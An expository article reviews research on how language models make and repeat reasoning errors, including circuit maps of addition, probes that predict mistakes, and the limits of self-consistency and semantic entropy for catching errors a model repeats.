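If the second rule fails to respond, 158, 168 and 178 tie. If the third fails, 158 ties with all the other numbers from 150 to 160. The model would not answer 417 in either case. The model misreads nothing in this example, but a reader who saw the answer 178 might decide that it had misread 68 as 48, since 226 − 48 is 178. The answer looks like a sensible misreading only because it shares some properties with the correct one.

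The example also shows how a fixed mechanism can produce errors that don't repeat. When a model turns its scores into probabilities, the odds between two candidates are e raised to the difference in their scores. A lead of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, while a lead of 0.5 gives about 1.6 to 1. If one weak rule shrinks 158's lead, the model will often give other answers when sampled. If a wrong answer takes a clear lead, the model will give it nearly every time.

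Nikankin and colleagues examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to find out why the method fails. The failed problems had slightly more relevant neurons than the problems the model got right, so a shortage of rules was not the reason. But together, those neurons supported the right answer slightly less. This fits the account, although the difference was small and doesn't explain which wrong number the model gave.

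Llama 3 8B's mistakes only partly match the prediction. On simple tasks with numbers below 1,000, its wrong answers tend to share most of their digits with the right answer but are not close to it in value. It also has trouble with comparisons that should be easy. When two numbers differed in a single digit, it misjudged which was larger 6 percent of the time when that digit was the units digit and 8 percent when it was the hundreds digit. Rules about last digits can explain an answer that is wrong by exactly ten, but when an answer is wrong by hundreds, the rules about size either failed too or have less influence than the example assumes.

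The account could also explain almost any wrong number after the fact, because with thousands of neurons, someone could find a combination of failures that fits. A much better test would be to measure the neurons' effects on a new problem, predict the runner-up, and only then look at the model's mistakes.

Errors can be predicted more precisely when the mechanism is fully known. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model, trained only to add, that works out the digits of the answer in separate parallel streams. If each stream checked for a carry by looking only one column to its right, the model would answer 4,903 instead of 5,003 for 4,996 + 7, because the carry has to pass through three columns. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add and checked its whole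 algorithm, including the rare cases, without finding any way for it to fail. Llama's rules are therefore a result of how it learned, and networks of this general type can do better.

### Two paths to a sum

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it uses two paths, which together give 95. One path estimates the size of the result, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 and for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

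When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the map contained no such steps. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it made a mistake.

The two paths would produce different errors from the schoolbook method. As a simplification, we can assume that the model picks, from the numbers with the right last digit, the one closest to its rough estimate.

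| What goes wrong with 36 + 59 | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook method: the carry is forgotten | 85 |
| Two paths: the rough estimate is below 90 | 85 |
| Two paths: the rough estimate is above 100 | 105 |
| Two paths: the last digit comes out as 4 | 94 |

A model that answers 85 when the correct sum is 95 looks as if it has dropped a carry, but a model that estimates the size of the sum instead of carrying could give the same answer. A sum that needs no carry, such as 32 + 54, can separate the two explanations. The schoolbook method has no carry to drop there, while a poor estimate could still turn 86 into 76 or 96. Errors that are ten too high would also count against the dropped carry, because dropping a carry makes the answer too low. Since two different procedures can give the same wrong number, a wrong answer that looks human does not by itself show that the model made a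 human mistake.

Haiku got 36 + 59 right, so these answers are predictions, not observed mistakes. But Lindsey and colleagues deliberately caused one error of the predicted type. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the correct answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku wrote 1998, in which only the last digit had changed, to match that of 9 + 9. This shows that the path for the last digit affects the answer, but not how often that path fails without intervention.

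A similar map suggests why a model might give an intermediate result as its final answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward saying "9". Other features respond to the remaining step and feed the 9 into the multiplication. Haiku correctly answered 27, but if those other features were too weak, we would expect it to say 9, much as a model might answer the question about the shop's pens with the number in stock before the sale. The model would then have answered part of the question correctly, without having misunderstood any of it.

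### Does the model's state show whether an error will repeat?

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's activations during a single answer reveal how it would answer if asked the same question again. The tests used four versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from a trivia quiz, so the results concern facts rather than reasoning.

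They asked the model each question 30 times at a temperature of 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to recognize each pattern from the model's activations for one further answer, generated by greedy decoding. The scores are AUROCs, which here measure the chance that the probe scores a random question with the pattern above a random question without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

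| Pattern over 30 answers | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Probes on the activations predict well when a model's answers will scatter, but only weakly when it will repeat a mistake. This may be because the activations mainly reflect how settled the answer is, in which case a repeated wrong answer would look much like a repeated right one. The scores alone can't confirm this, because each probe had to separate one pattern from all the others combined, and we don't know which ones it confused.

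The probe results also don't establish that the model represents its future errors. Questions that get more than ten different answers are probably about obscure subjects, so a probe that detected only unfamiliar names could do well on them. Comparing questions about equally obscure subjects would show whether the probe detects anything more specific.

A model can repeat a mistake even when it has information favoring the right answer. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones and had it choose among the 30 samples. In some groups of questions where the model was mostly wrong but had produced the right answer at least once, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. There was plenty of room to improve, since a majority vote does badly on such questions, and the probe had been trained on marked answers. Still, it could only have learned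 to choose well if the model represented right and wrong answers differently. Similarly, GPT-4 rejected its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately.

### What a faulty step looks like

In the arithmetic studies, researchers traced how a model reaches an answer and then reasoned about how it might fail. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) directly compared maps of a model's internal computation during right and wrong steps. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and the school maths problems in GSM8K. They chose a model without special training in reasoning because the searching and backtracking that such training produces would make individual steps harder to study.

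Like Lindsey and colleagues, they replaced the model's neurons with more interpretable features. They drew a map for each step and summarized it with measurements such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to tell right steps from wrong ones using these measurements. They kept each solution only up to its first mistake, because people who checked the labels had disagreed mostly about later steps, which may be valid but rest on a false result.

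The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test problems.

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best method without maps | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

On average, wrong steps differ clearly from correct ones in arithmetic, but only moderately in word problems. Even in arithmetic, the difference is too small to identify most errors individually. Only 1.2 percent of the arithmetic steps were wrong. A threshold that caught 95 percent of the wrong steps would also flag 37 percent of the correct ones, so about 97 in 100 flagged steps would be correct. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as a research tool, not a practical checker.

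Some of the method's lead over other methods may come from how Zhao and colleagues set up the baselines. Their ordinary probes averaged the activations over the whole step, which could weaken the signal, and scored at most 0.56. Orgad and colleagues' probes reached 0.92 or more on maths questions by reading the activations at the exact tokens that state the answer. The tasks also differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

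The classifiers transferred poorly between types of problem, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that each type has its own pattern of failure. The poor transfer could also come from the cut-off values that this kind of classifier learns, for example that a step with more than a certain number of active features is suspect. If steps in word problems always activate more features than steps in arithmetic, a cut-off learned on one type would fail on the other, even if errors change the maps in the same direction for both. Measuring each step against the average for its own type of problem would test this.

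Orgad and colleagues' results make the first explanation more plausible, since they found a similar lack of transfer with a different method. Their probes seemed to transfer between tasks, but mostly did no better than the model's output probabilities alone. The exceptions were tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual question. Neither study found an internal sign of error that works for every kind of problem.

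The maps also contain much of the signal before the model writes the faulty step. When Zhao and colleagues drew them at the end of the previous step, the AUROC was 0.86 for arithmetic, compared with 0.92 afterward, and for GSM8K it was 0.70 both times. A map drawn before a calculation can't show that the calculation went wrong, but it might reflect a bad plan or a hard step ahead. The higher arithmetic score afterward is better evidence that the mistake itself leaves a trace.

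In a plot of the measurements, wrong steps overlapped with some of the correct ones, while other correct steps lay in an area with no errors. Zhao and colleagues call many of the errors "near misses". If they are right, a wrong step usually comes from much the same process as a correct one, and an observer should not expect to find an obvious fault.

The researchers used the maps to correct two errors. In the first, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7, and answered 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the map showed that a feature associated with multiplying was unusually active in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected the second error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

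The first of these errors is coherent in most of the senses used here. The answer 105 is correct for 7 × (5 + 9) + 7, which is the same expression without its outer parentheses. The last step also follows from the one before. The error has an identifiable cause, since the model did not do the multiplication without that feature. Qu and Gomes located the failures on irrelevant facts at a similar point, where a model chooses its operations.

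Two corrected errors are too few to tell how often a single feature is responsible, and it is unclear from the experiment why this one became active too early. The cause may have been the 7 and the multiplication sign at the start of the expression, or a tendency to work from left to right. Reordering the expression to ((5 + 9) + 7) × 7 would help separate these causes. Leaving the feature switched off wouldn't fix the problem, because the model needs to multiply in the next step.

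## Can a failure be predicted before the answer is finished?

Signs of a mistake sometimes appear inside a model before it writes the faulty step, but only someone with the model's files can read them. Users of a commercial service see only the text and sometimes the token probabilities. Researchers have used both the internal signs and this visible output to predict errors in unfinished answers.

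Predicting that a model will answer wrongly is different from predicting which wrong answer it will give. Suppose a model working on the question about the shop's pens seems unsure about 12 × 8. An observer might predict from that uncertainty alone that its answer will be wrong. If the model then writes 86, the observer can predict that it will answer 56, but only if the error follows a pattern.

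### Warning signs in the probabilities

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, try to predict whether an answer will be wrong, but not what the answer will be. They had models reason step by step and recorded how each model spread its probability over the next tokens. One of their five signals is the margin between the two most likely tokens, which is 0.84 if "96" has a probability of 90 percent and "86" has 6 percent. A margin near zero means the two are almost tied. The other signals are the entropy of the probabilities, how improbable the top token is, how many tokens it takes to cover 90 percent of the probability, and what share of the candidates are nearly as likely as the top one.

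They computed the average and maximum of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens of a trace, which gives ten numbers for each length. For each length, they trained a simple classifier on those numbers to separate wrong answers from right ones. They compared it with a classifier that used the same ten measurements over the full trace, up to the point where the model states its answer.

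The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the classifier flags. Flagging more answers raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about the same as the failure rate, so a score of 0.4 is good if 10 percent of the answers are wrong but no better than guessing if 40 percent are.

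Thoria and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a **committed failure**, the model settles on a wrong path early. The classifier performs best when given only an early part of the trace, and later tokens make it worse. The trace length at which it performs best is the **commitment point**. In **persistent uncertainty**, the model never settles on a path, and the classifier keeps improving until it has the full trace.

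They applied these labels to 23 combinations of a model and a test, not to single answers. The models ranged from Qwen3.5 2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tests covered maths, science and programming. They classed 14 combinations as committed and 9 as persistent, and report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23. The table shows six of the combinations and, for each, the early window that gained most over the full trace.

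| Model and test | Label | Best early window | Gain over full trace (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | Committed | 256 tokens | 0.060 (0.016 to 0.132) |
| Gemma 4 31B, LiveCodeBench | Committed | 256 tokens | 0.056 (0.015 to 0.105) |
| Qwen3.5 2B, GSM8K | Committed | 256 tokens | 0.005 (−0.036 to 0.045) |
| Qwen3.5 9B, GPQA-Diamond | Persistent | 400 tokens | 0.029 (−0.093 to 0.156) |
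| Qwen3.5 122B, LiveCodeBench | Persistent | 128 tokens | 0.016 (−0.051 to 0.082) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | Persistent | 2,048 tokens | −0.005 (−0.014 to 0.001) |

The first two rows are reasonable evidence that an early window can work better than the full trace. The next three are too uncertain to support either label, and the one with the smallest gain is labeled committed.

Even if the classifier does clearly better with the first 256 tokens than with the full trace, that doesn't show that the model had stopped considering alternatives. The full trace includes those tokens, so it contains at least as much information, but the classifier can still do worse with it because averaging over thousands of tokens may dilute a useful early signal. To show that the model had stopped considering alternatives, one would have to restart it many times from the commitment point and check whether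 it kept reaching the same answer.

### Is the evidence circular?

Thoria and colleagues class a combination as committed only if its gain is positive, so all 14 committed combinations had to show a positive gain. They nevertheless report this result as matching their prediction, and put the odds of it happening by chance at about 1 in 16,000, the same as 14 heads in a row from a fair coin.

The figure of 20 out of 23 has the same problem, because it consists of those 14 plus six of the nine persistent combinations. A fair coin comes up heads at least six times in nine about a quarter of the time, so the part of the result that wasn't guaranteed is weak evidence. Thoria and colleagues describe the three exceptions as having gains of about 0.002, practically zero, but the gain in the table for one of them, Qwen3.5 122B on LiveCodeBench, is 0.016. The 0.002 figure matches its gain at the 2,048-token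 window, whereas the gains for the committed combinations come from their best windows.

Under their formal definition, uncertainty is persistent only if no early window beats the full trace. In their detailed results, at least one early window beats it in four of the nine combinations, including Qwen3.5 9B on GPQA-Diamond, which they count as a success.

The average gain over the 14 committed combinations was 0.013, which is probably an overestimate. Choosing the best of several windows favors those that did well by luck, and averaging only the combinations with positive gains adds to the bias. The gain was statistically distinguishable from zero in three of the 14, and with so many comparisons, one or two of those could be due to chance. A fairer test would use half of the questions to choose the label and the window, and the other half to measure the gain.

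The two kinds of failure may still exist. Gemma 4's results on MATH-500 showed no early gain overall, but when Thoria and colleagues split them by difficulty, they classed the three easier groups as committed and the hardest as persistent. A model could plausibly settle quickly on easier problems and stay unsure on harder ones. But the researchers made the split after seeing that the overall figure seemed to mix the two kinds, so the idea needs a test on new data.

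### Does a committed model repeat its mistake?

A model can commit firmly to a wrong answer within one trace without making the same error in other traces. Suppose it writes 12 × 8 = 86 in 6 percent of its samples and then nearly always continues to the wrong answer, 56. Self-consistency, which takes a vote over many samples, would easily correct this error because most samples don't contain it. Thoria and colleagues argue that a model that commits to a wrong path can produce the same wrong answer in every sample, which would make self-consistency useless, but that would require the model to make the same commitment in every trace.

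They tested this only indirectly, although they could have compared the wrong answers from different samples. For three models on GPQA-Diamond, they collected 15 answers per question and used the level of agreement to predict failure. Agreement was a much better predictor, scoring about 0.78 compared with about 0.42 for the signals from a single trace, though a single trace takes much less compute.

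Combining the two methods improved on agreement alone by 0.026 for Gemma 4, which was classed as committed on this test, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for two Qwen models with persistent uncertainty. Gemma gained the least, although it should have gained the most from a second signal if agreement fails mainly for committed models. However, all three gains are too uncertain for their order to mean much.

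They also tried using the single-trace signals to decide which questions need 15 samples. When they skipped the 30 percent of questions that looked safest, they skipped none of the 20 questions on which Gemma's vote failed and about two of the 24 failures for Qwen3.5 9B. This could save a lot of computing, but a difference of two questions doesn't show that the method works better for committed models.

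### Longer traces

The length of a trace is an even simpler warning sign. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models with 7 or 32 billion parameters on ten sets of questions. Longer traces were more likely to end in a wrong answer. Averaged over the tests, length separated right from wrong answers about as well as asking the model how confident it was, and the two AUROCs were within two or three points of each other. Putting the two measures on the same scale and adding them worked best in 110 of 120 comparisons among the larger models.

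Devic and colleagues found that length became a useful signal only after models were trained in reasoning. Althoubi predicted a similar difference but didn't find it. On MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, and a Gemma model with no reasoning training scored highest. Althoubi concludes that length is a useful signal only on tasks where answers really vary in length. This might reconcile the two results, since Devic and colleagues included trivia questions, where a model without reasoning training has little to write.

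Length may predict errors mainly because hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors. Hägele and colleagues found that longer and shorter answers to the same question were about equally accurate, which suggests that length is better at identifying hard questions than bad attempts at them. Devic and colleagues report that length still predicts errors after adjusting for difficulty, so the two results still need to be reconciled.

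A threshold chosen on one test may not work on another. Althoubi found that length predicted failure less well on tests other than the one used to fit the predictor, with AUROC falling by 0.08 to 0.22. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 on its shortest quarter of traces to 0.58 on its longest, so flagging long traces would have flagged its better answers.

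An observer can notice that a trace has already run unusually long, though its full length isn't known until it ends. Neither the length so far nor the full length helps predict which wrong answer will follow.

### Uncertainty that rises along the way

A model can be unsure of its next word without being unsure of its answer. If it wavers between "so" and "therefore", the entropy of the next token is high, but the choice hardly matters. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty about the final answer. (This is a different Zhao from the one whose group mapped faulty steps inside Llama.)

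After each step, Zhao has the model finish the solution five times and computes the entropy of the five answers, which is 0 if they all agree. A trace is "monotone" if the entropy never rises by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next.

On the full GSM8K test, monotone traces were correct 93.2 percent of the time and non-monotone traces 81.7 percent. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7 and 30.4 percent. Accuracy also varied with the number of rises, and GSM8K traces with two rises were correct only 72.3 percent of the time.

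In a smaller pilot of 300 GSM8K problems, the total fall in entropy did not predict success. It was slightly larger for wrong answers, because some traces quickly settled on a wrong answer. A committed failure should look like this, and Zhao's method does not detect it. In the pilot, 69 of the 221 monotone traces were wrong.

The pilot also tested how early a failure could be predicted. Traces that were monotone over the first two changes in entropy were correct 65.7 percent of the time, and the others 49.0 percent. That gap is about three-quarters of the one found using the whole trace. These figures may be unreliable, because the pilot's overall accuracy was 63 percent and the full run's was about 90 percent. That difference is far too large to be chance, so something else about the setup probably changed. In three further runs with different random seeds, the whole-trace gap averaged 9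 points, compared with 22 in the pilot.

Longer traces also have more opportunities for a rise in uncertainty. Zhao found that the link with correctness remained after adjusting for length, but preferring shorter traces ranked the answers equally well overall. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* also uses the shape of the uncertainty, including its slope, to predict correctness in five models, with AUROCs of up to 0.807.

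Zhao uses the five answers only to measure uncertainty, so his method predicts whether the model will fail, but not which wrong answer it will give. The most common of the five is also a forecast of the model's answer, and checking how often that forecast is right would require nothing extra.

### Where one token changes the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, do track particular answers. They take one reply from a model and go through it token by token. At each position, they try the likely alternatives to the token the model wrote, have the model finish the reply many times from each, and record the final answers. The chance of each final answer at position t is:

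oₜ = Σ p(w) × oₜ,w

Here, p(w) is the probability that the model writes token w next, and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after it does.

In the pens example, suppose the model has a 6 percent chance of writing 86 as the product, and 95 percent of the continuations after 86 end with the answer 56. If no other token leads to 56, the probability of that answer is 0.06 × 0.95, or about 6 percent, just before the model writes the product, and 95 percent just after it writes 86. Bigelow and colleagues call a token that changes the outcome this much a **forking token**.

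They found many examples in GPT-3.5. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token of the reply, when the model suddenly became almost certain to answer Mia Sara. Some forks were at punctuation marks or small words such as "that" and "who", where a reader would not expect the choice to affect the answer.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples in which the fork leads to an intelligible mistake. In one, Llama 3.2 3B wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and then left the host of the birthday party out of the count. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer. We can describe the original error exactly, as a missing step, although it began with a choice of punctuation. These three cases were selected,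 so they can't show how often this happens.

An error that begins at a fork can depend on the random seed and still be easy to predict once the model has taken the wrong path.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether they could still change a model's answer after a fork. In one of their problems, a book makes a 10 percent profit when it sells for 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3 percent profit. Llama 3.2 3B found the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss" and answered "3% loss".

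To steer the model toward the right answer, they compared its activations in 500 runs that ended with that answer and 500 that didn't, then added the average difference to its activations during a new run. This worked fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Steering tended to work better at tokens in this reply where the right answer was still more likely (correlation 0.57). This is more direct evidence that the model commits to an answer than a peak in a classifier's score, but they tried it on only four problems, chosen because the model was uncertain about them.

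Resampling at every token is too slow for a practical warning system, since analyzing one reply can take millions of tokens. Zur and colleagues therefore trained probes to estimate the chance of each final answer from Llama's activations at a single token. On a measure where 0 is perfect, the probes scored 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Probes on a different model, Gemma 2 2B, scored 0.19 when that model was given Llama's text. Most of the useful information was therefore in the text, and Llama's own activations added a little more. The probes were tested on new tokens but not on new questions, where they may perform much worse than these scores suggest.

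### Reading the answer before the model writes it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes that work on new questions. They tested the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The probes use the activations for the trace so far to predict which option the model will eventually choose, whether or not it is correct. They also interrupted the models to make them answer immediately, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the unfinished text had reached an answer.

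On MMLU, the probe and the interruption predicted the final choice well from the start, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times. The probe assigned the same option a probability above 90 percent throughout. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

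A probe's predicted answer can change even after early high confidence. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer that would suit Python 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3 and switched to a different option. If the model had been stopped before then, its answer would have been wrong. Across MMLU, however, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97 percent of its accuracy and used 68 percent fewer tokens when Boppana and colleagues stopped it as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident.

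*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) likewise finds that a model's preference among a fixed set of answers settles before the model starts writing its answer, including when the answer is wrong. However, the study identifies this moment in retrospect. While the trace is still running, an observer can't be sure the preference won't change again.

These studies come closest to predicting which mistake a model will make, but the accuracy Boppana and colleagues report covers right and wrong answers together. If a model gets 90 percent of the questions right, a probe that always identified the correct option would predict 90 percent of the model's choices but none of the model's errors. A better test would count only the questions the model gets wrong. It would also compare the probe with a method that needs no access to the model's activations, such as copying another model's wrong answer,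 since models often make the same mistakes.

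## Are coherent errors easier to detect than arbitrary ones?

Coherent errors in a finished answer are easier to detect if someone knows their pattern in advance. Otherwise, they can be hard to detect. Many automatic methods look for disagreement between samples, so they miss an error that the model repeats. People and programs that read the model's reasoning look for something out of place, and they find little in an error that fits the question or follows from earlier steps.

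### Disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy is the method that Farquhar and colleagues designed to detect confabulations. They ask a model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1 and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The score is the entropy of the groups, which Graham and colleagues also used to measure contradictions between replies. The full version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but a simpler version just counts the answers and works about as well. This is what the simpler version gives for the question about the shop's pens, where the correct answer is 66:

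| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 66 ten times | 0 |
| 56 ten times | 0 |
| 66 four times, 56 three times, 96 three times | 1.09 |
| 30 four times, 56 three times, 96 three times | 1.09 |

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The score depends only on how the answers are spread, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer looks as certain as one that is always right.

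Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five question sets, one of which was maths word problems. Its average AUROC over the 30 pairings of model and question set was 0.790. A classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including those the model would repeat if asked again. Semantic entropy can't detect repeated errors, but it still beat a classifier that could in principle learn to detect them. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that confabulations are a principal category of errors. That inference is a little weak, because the classifier may have done badly for other reasons, such as having only 400 training examples per set. They also left out the reference passages that came with some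 questions, to make the models confabulate. In ordinary use, where a model is often given the relevant document, a smaller share of its errors might be confabulations.

### When more votes make the answer worse

Self-consistency also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If a model is right in 40 percent of its samples, the right answer usually wins the vote when the mistakes are divided evenly among three wrong answers and usually loses when they are all the same. Taking more samples makes the difference larger:

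| How the wrong answers are spread | Chance that one sample is right | Chance that a vote of 11 is right | Chance that a vote of 51 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers with 20% each | 40% | 63% | Over 90% |
| One answer with 60% | 40% | 25% | About 7% |

When the model has a single popular mistake, the user would do better to take one sample than to hold a vote. Vote share and semantic entropy also make the wrong answer look more reliable than the right one. The winning answer typically has 60 percent of the votes when it is wrong and 40 percent when it is right, and semantic entropy is about 0.67 when it is wrong and 1.33 when it is right.

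### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues studied the most extreme version of this problem. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

This definition is strict because one sample with a different answer makes an error inconsistent. A model that repeats a mistake 95 percent of the time would produce a self-consistent error in fewer than half of its sets of 15. But the low temperature makes the definition looser by making agreement more likely. Suppose the answer depends on one token, and at a temperature of 1 the model would choose the wrong token 80 percent of the time and the right one otherwise. Halving the temperature raises the odds of the wrong token from 4:1 to 16:1, and all 15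 samples will then be wrong about 40 percent of the time.

They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from SciQ, a science dataset, and TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, so the results mainly concern knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If inconsistent errors fall from 30 to 10 while self-consistent errors stay at 10, for example, the self-consistent share rises from a quarter to a half. A detector that relies on disagreement would then miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

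To compare detection methods fairly, Tan and colleagues built one set of answers whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all inconsistent. The two sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
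| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors about as well as guessing or worse, with scores between 0.36 and 0.54 across the four models and two sets of questions. The definition almost guarantees this result, because a self-consistent error is one on which the samples agree. Its entropy should therefore be close to zero, whereas correct answers sometimes vary and so have higher entropy.

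The drop in the other methods' performance is more informative, because none of them compares samples. A model that always gives the same wrong answer probably assigns it a high probability, so the token probabilities resemble those of a correct answer. Thoria and colleagues describe similar committed failures, except that here the model commits to the same error in every sample. The probes also do worse on these errors. The activations still differ from those for correct answers, but the difference is smaller or harder to find.

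### Asking a second model

The last row of the table uses Tan and colleagues' own method, the cross-model probe. They give the first model's question and answer to a second model, the verifier, and record the verifier's activations as it reads them. The verifier doesn't write an answer or a verdict. They train a second probe on its activations and combine the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

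The weight λ is the value between 0 and 1 that works best on a separate set of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier was Qwen2.5 14B. Reading an answer once takes much less computation than generating ten or twenty new ones, but the method needs marked answers for training and access to both models' files.

They expected this to work because different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. But Llama is five times the size of Qwen, so the overlap may be low partly because the larger model answers more questions correctly. That would make it a good checker even if the two models had similar blind spots.

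Their comparison of verifiers suggests that size matters more than having a different developer. All the answers in it came from Qwen2.5 7B, whose own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors in SciQ:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

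With the verifier's probe alone, models of similar size do about equally well regardless of family. Combining the probes gives the Llama verifiers an advantage of about 0.01. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weight λ was 1, which ignores the first model's activations.

### High agreement on hard questions

Users of commercial models usually can't read activations, so many systems treat agreement between samples as a measure of confidence. Kaihua Ding tested this practice in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using coursework from 53 students in a graduate computer science class. Each asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family hard questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME, repeating each question 50 times, for a total of 265,000 samples.

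Agreement weakly predicted whether the most common answer was right, with a rank correlation between 0.20 and 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and test. The table gives the GPQA-Diamond results, in which each entry is one student's 50 answers to one question. The last column follows from the model's overall error rate.

| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
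|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1's repeated answers to a question matched more often than the smaller models' did, but when at least 80 percent of them matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's answers matched less often on the same questions and were slightly more accurate, so high agreement was a better sign of a correct answer in the smaller model. High agreement was more reliable still when the models wrote out a chain of thought, although different students collected those samples on partly different questions.

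Many of these errors recurred when different people asked the question in their own words. On 28 percent of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked. "Confidently wrong" means that at least 80 percent of the samples agreed and no more than 30 percent were correct. Each question had only about 2.5 students on average, so "every student" often means two or three.

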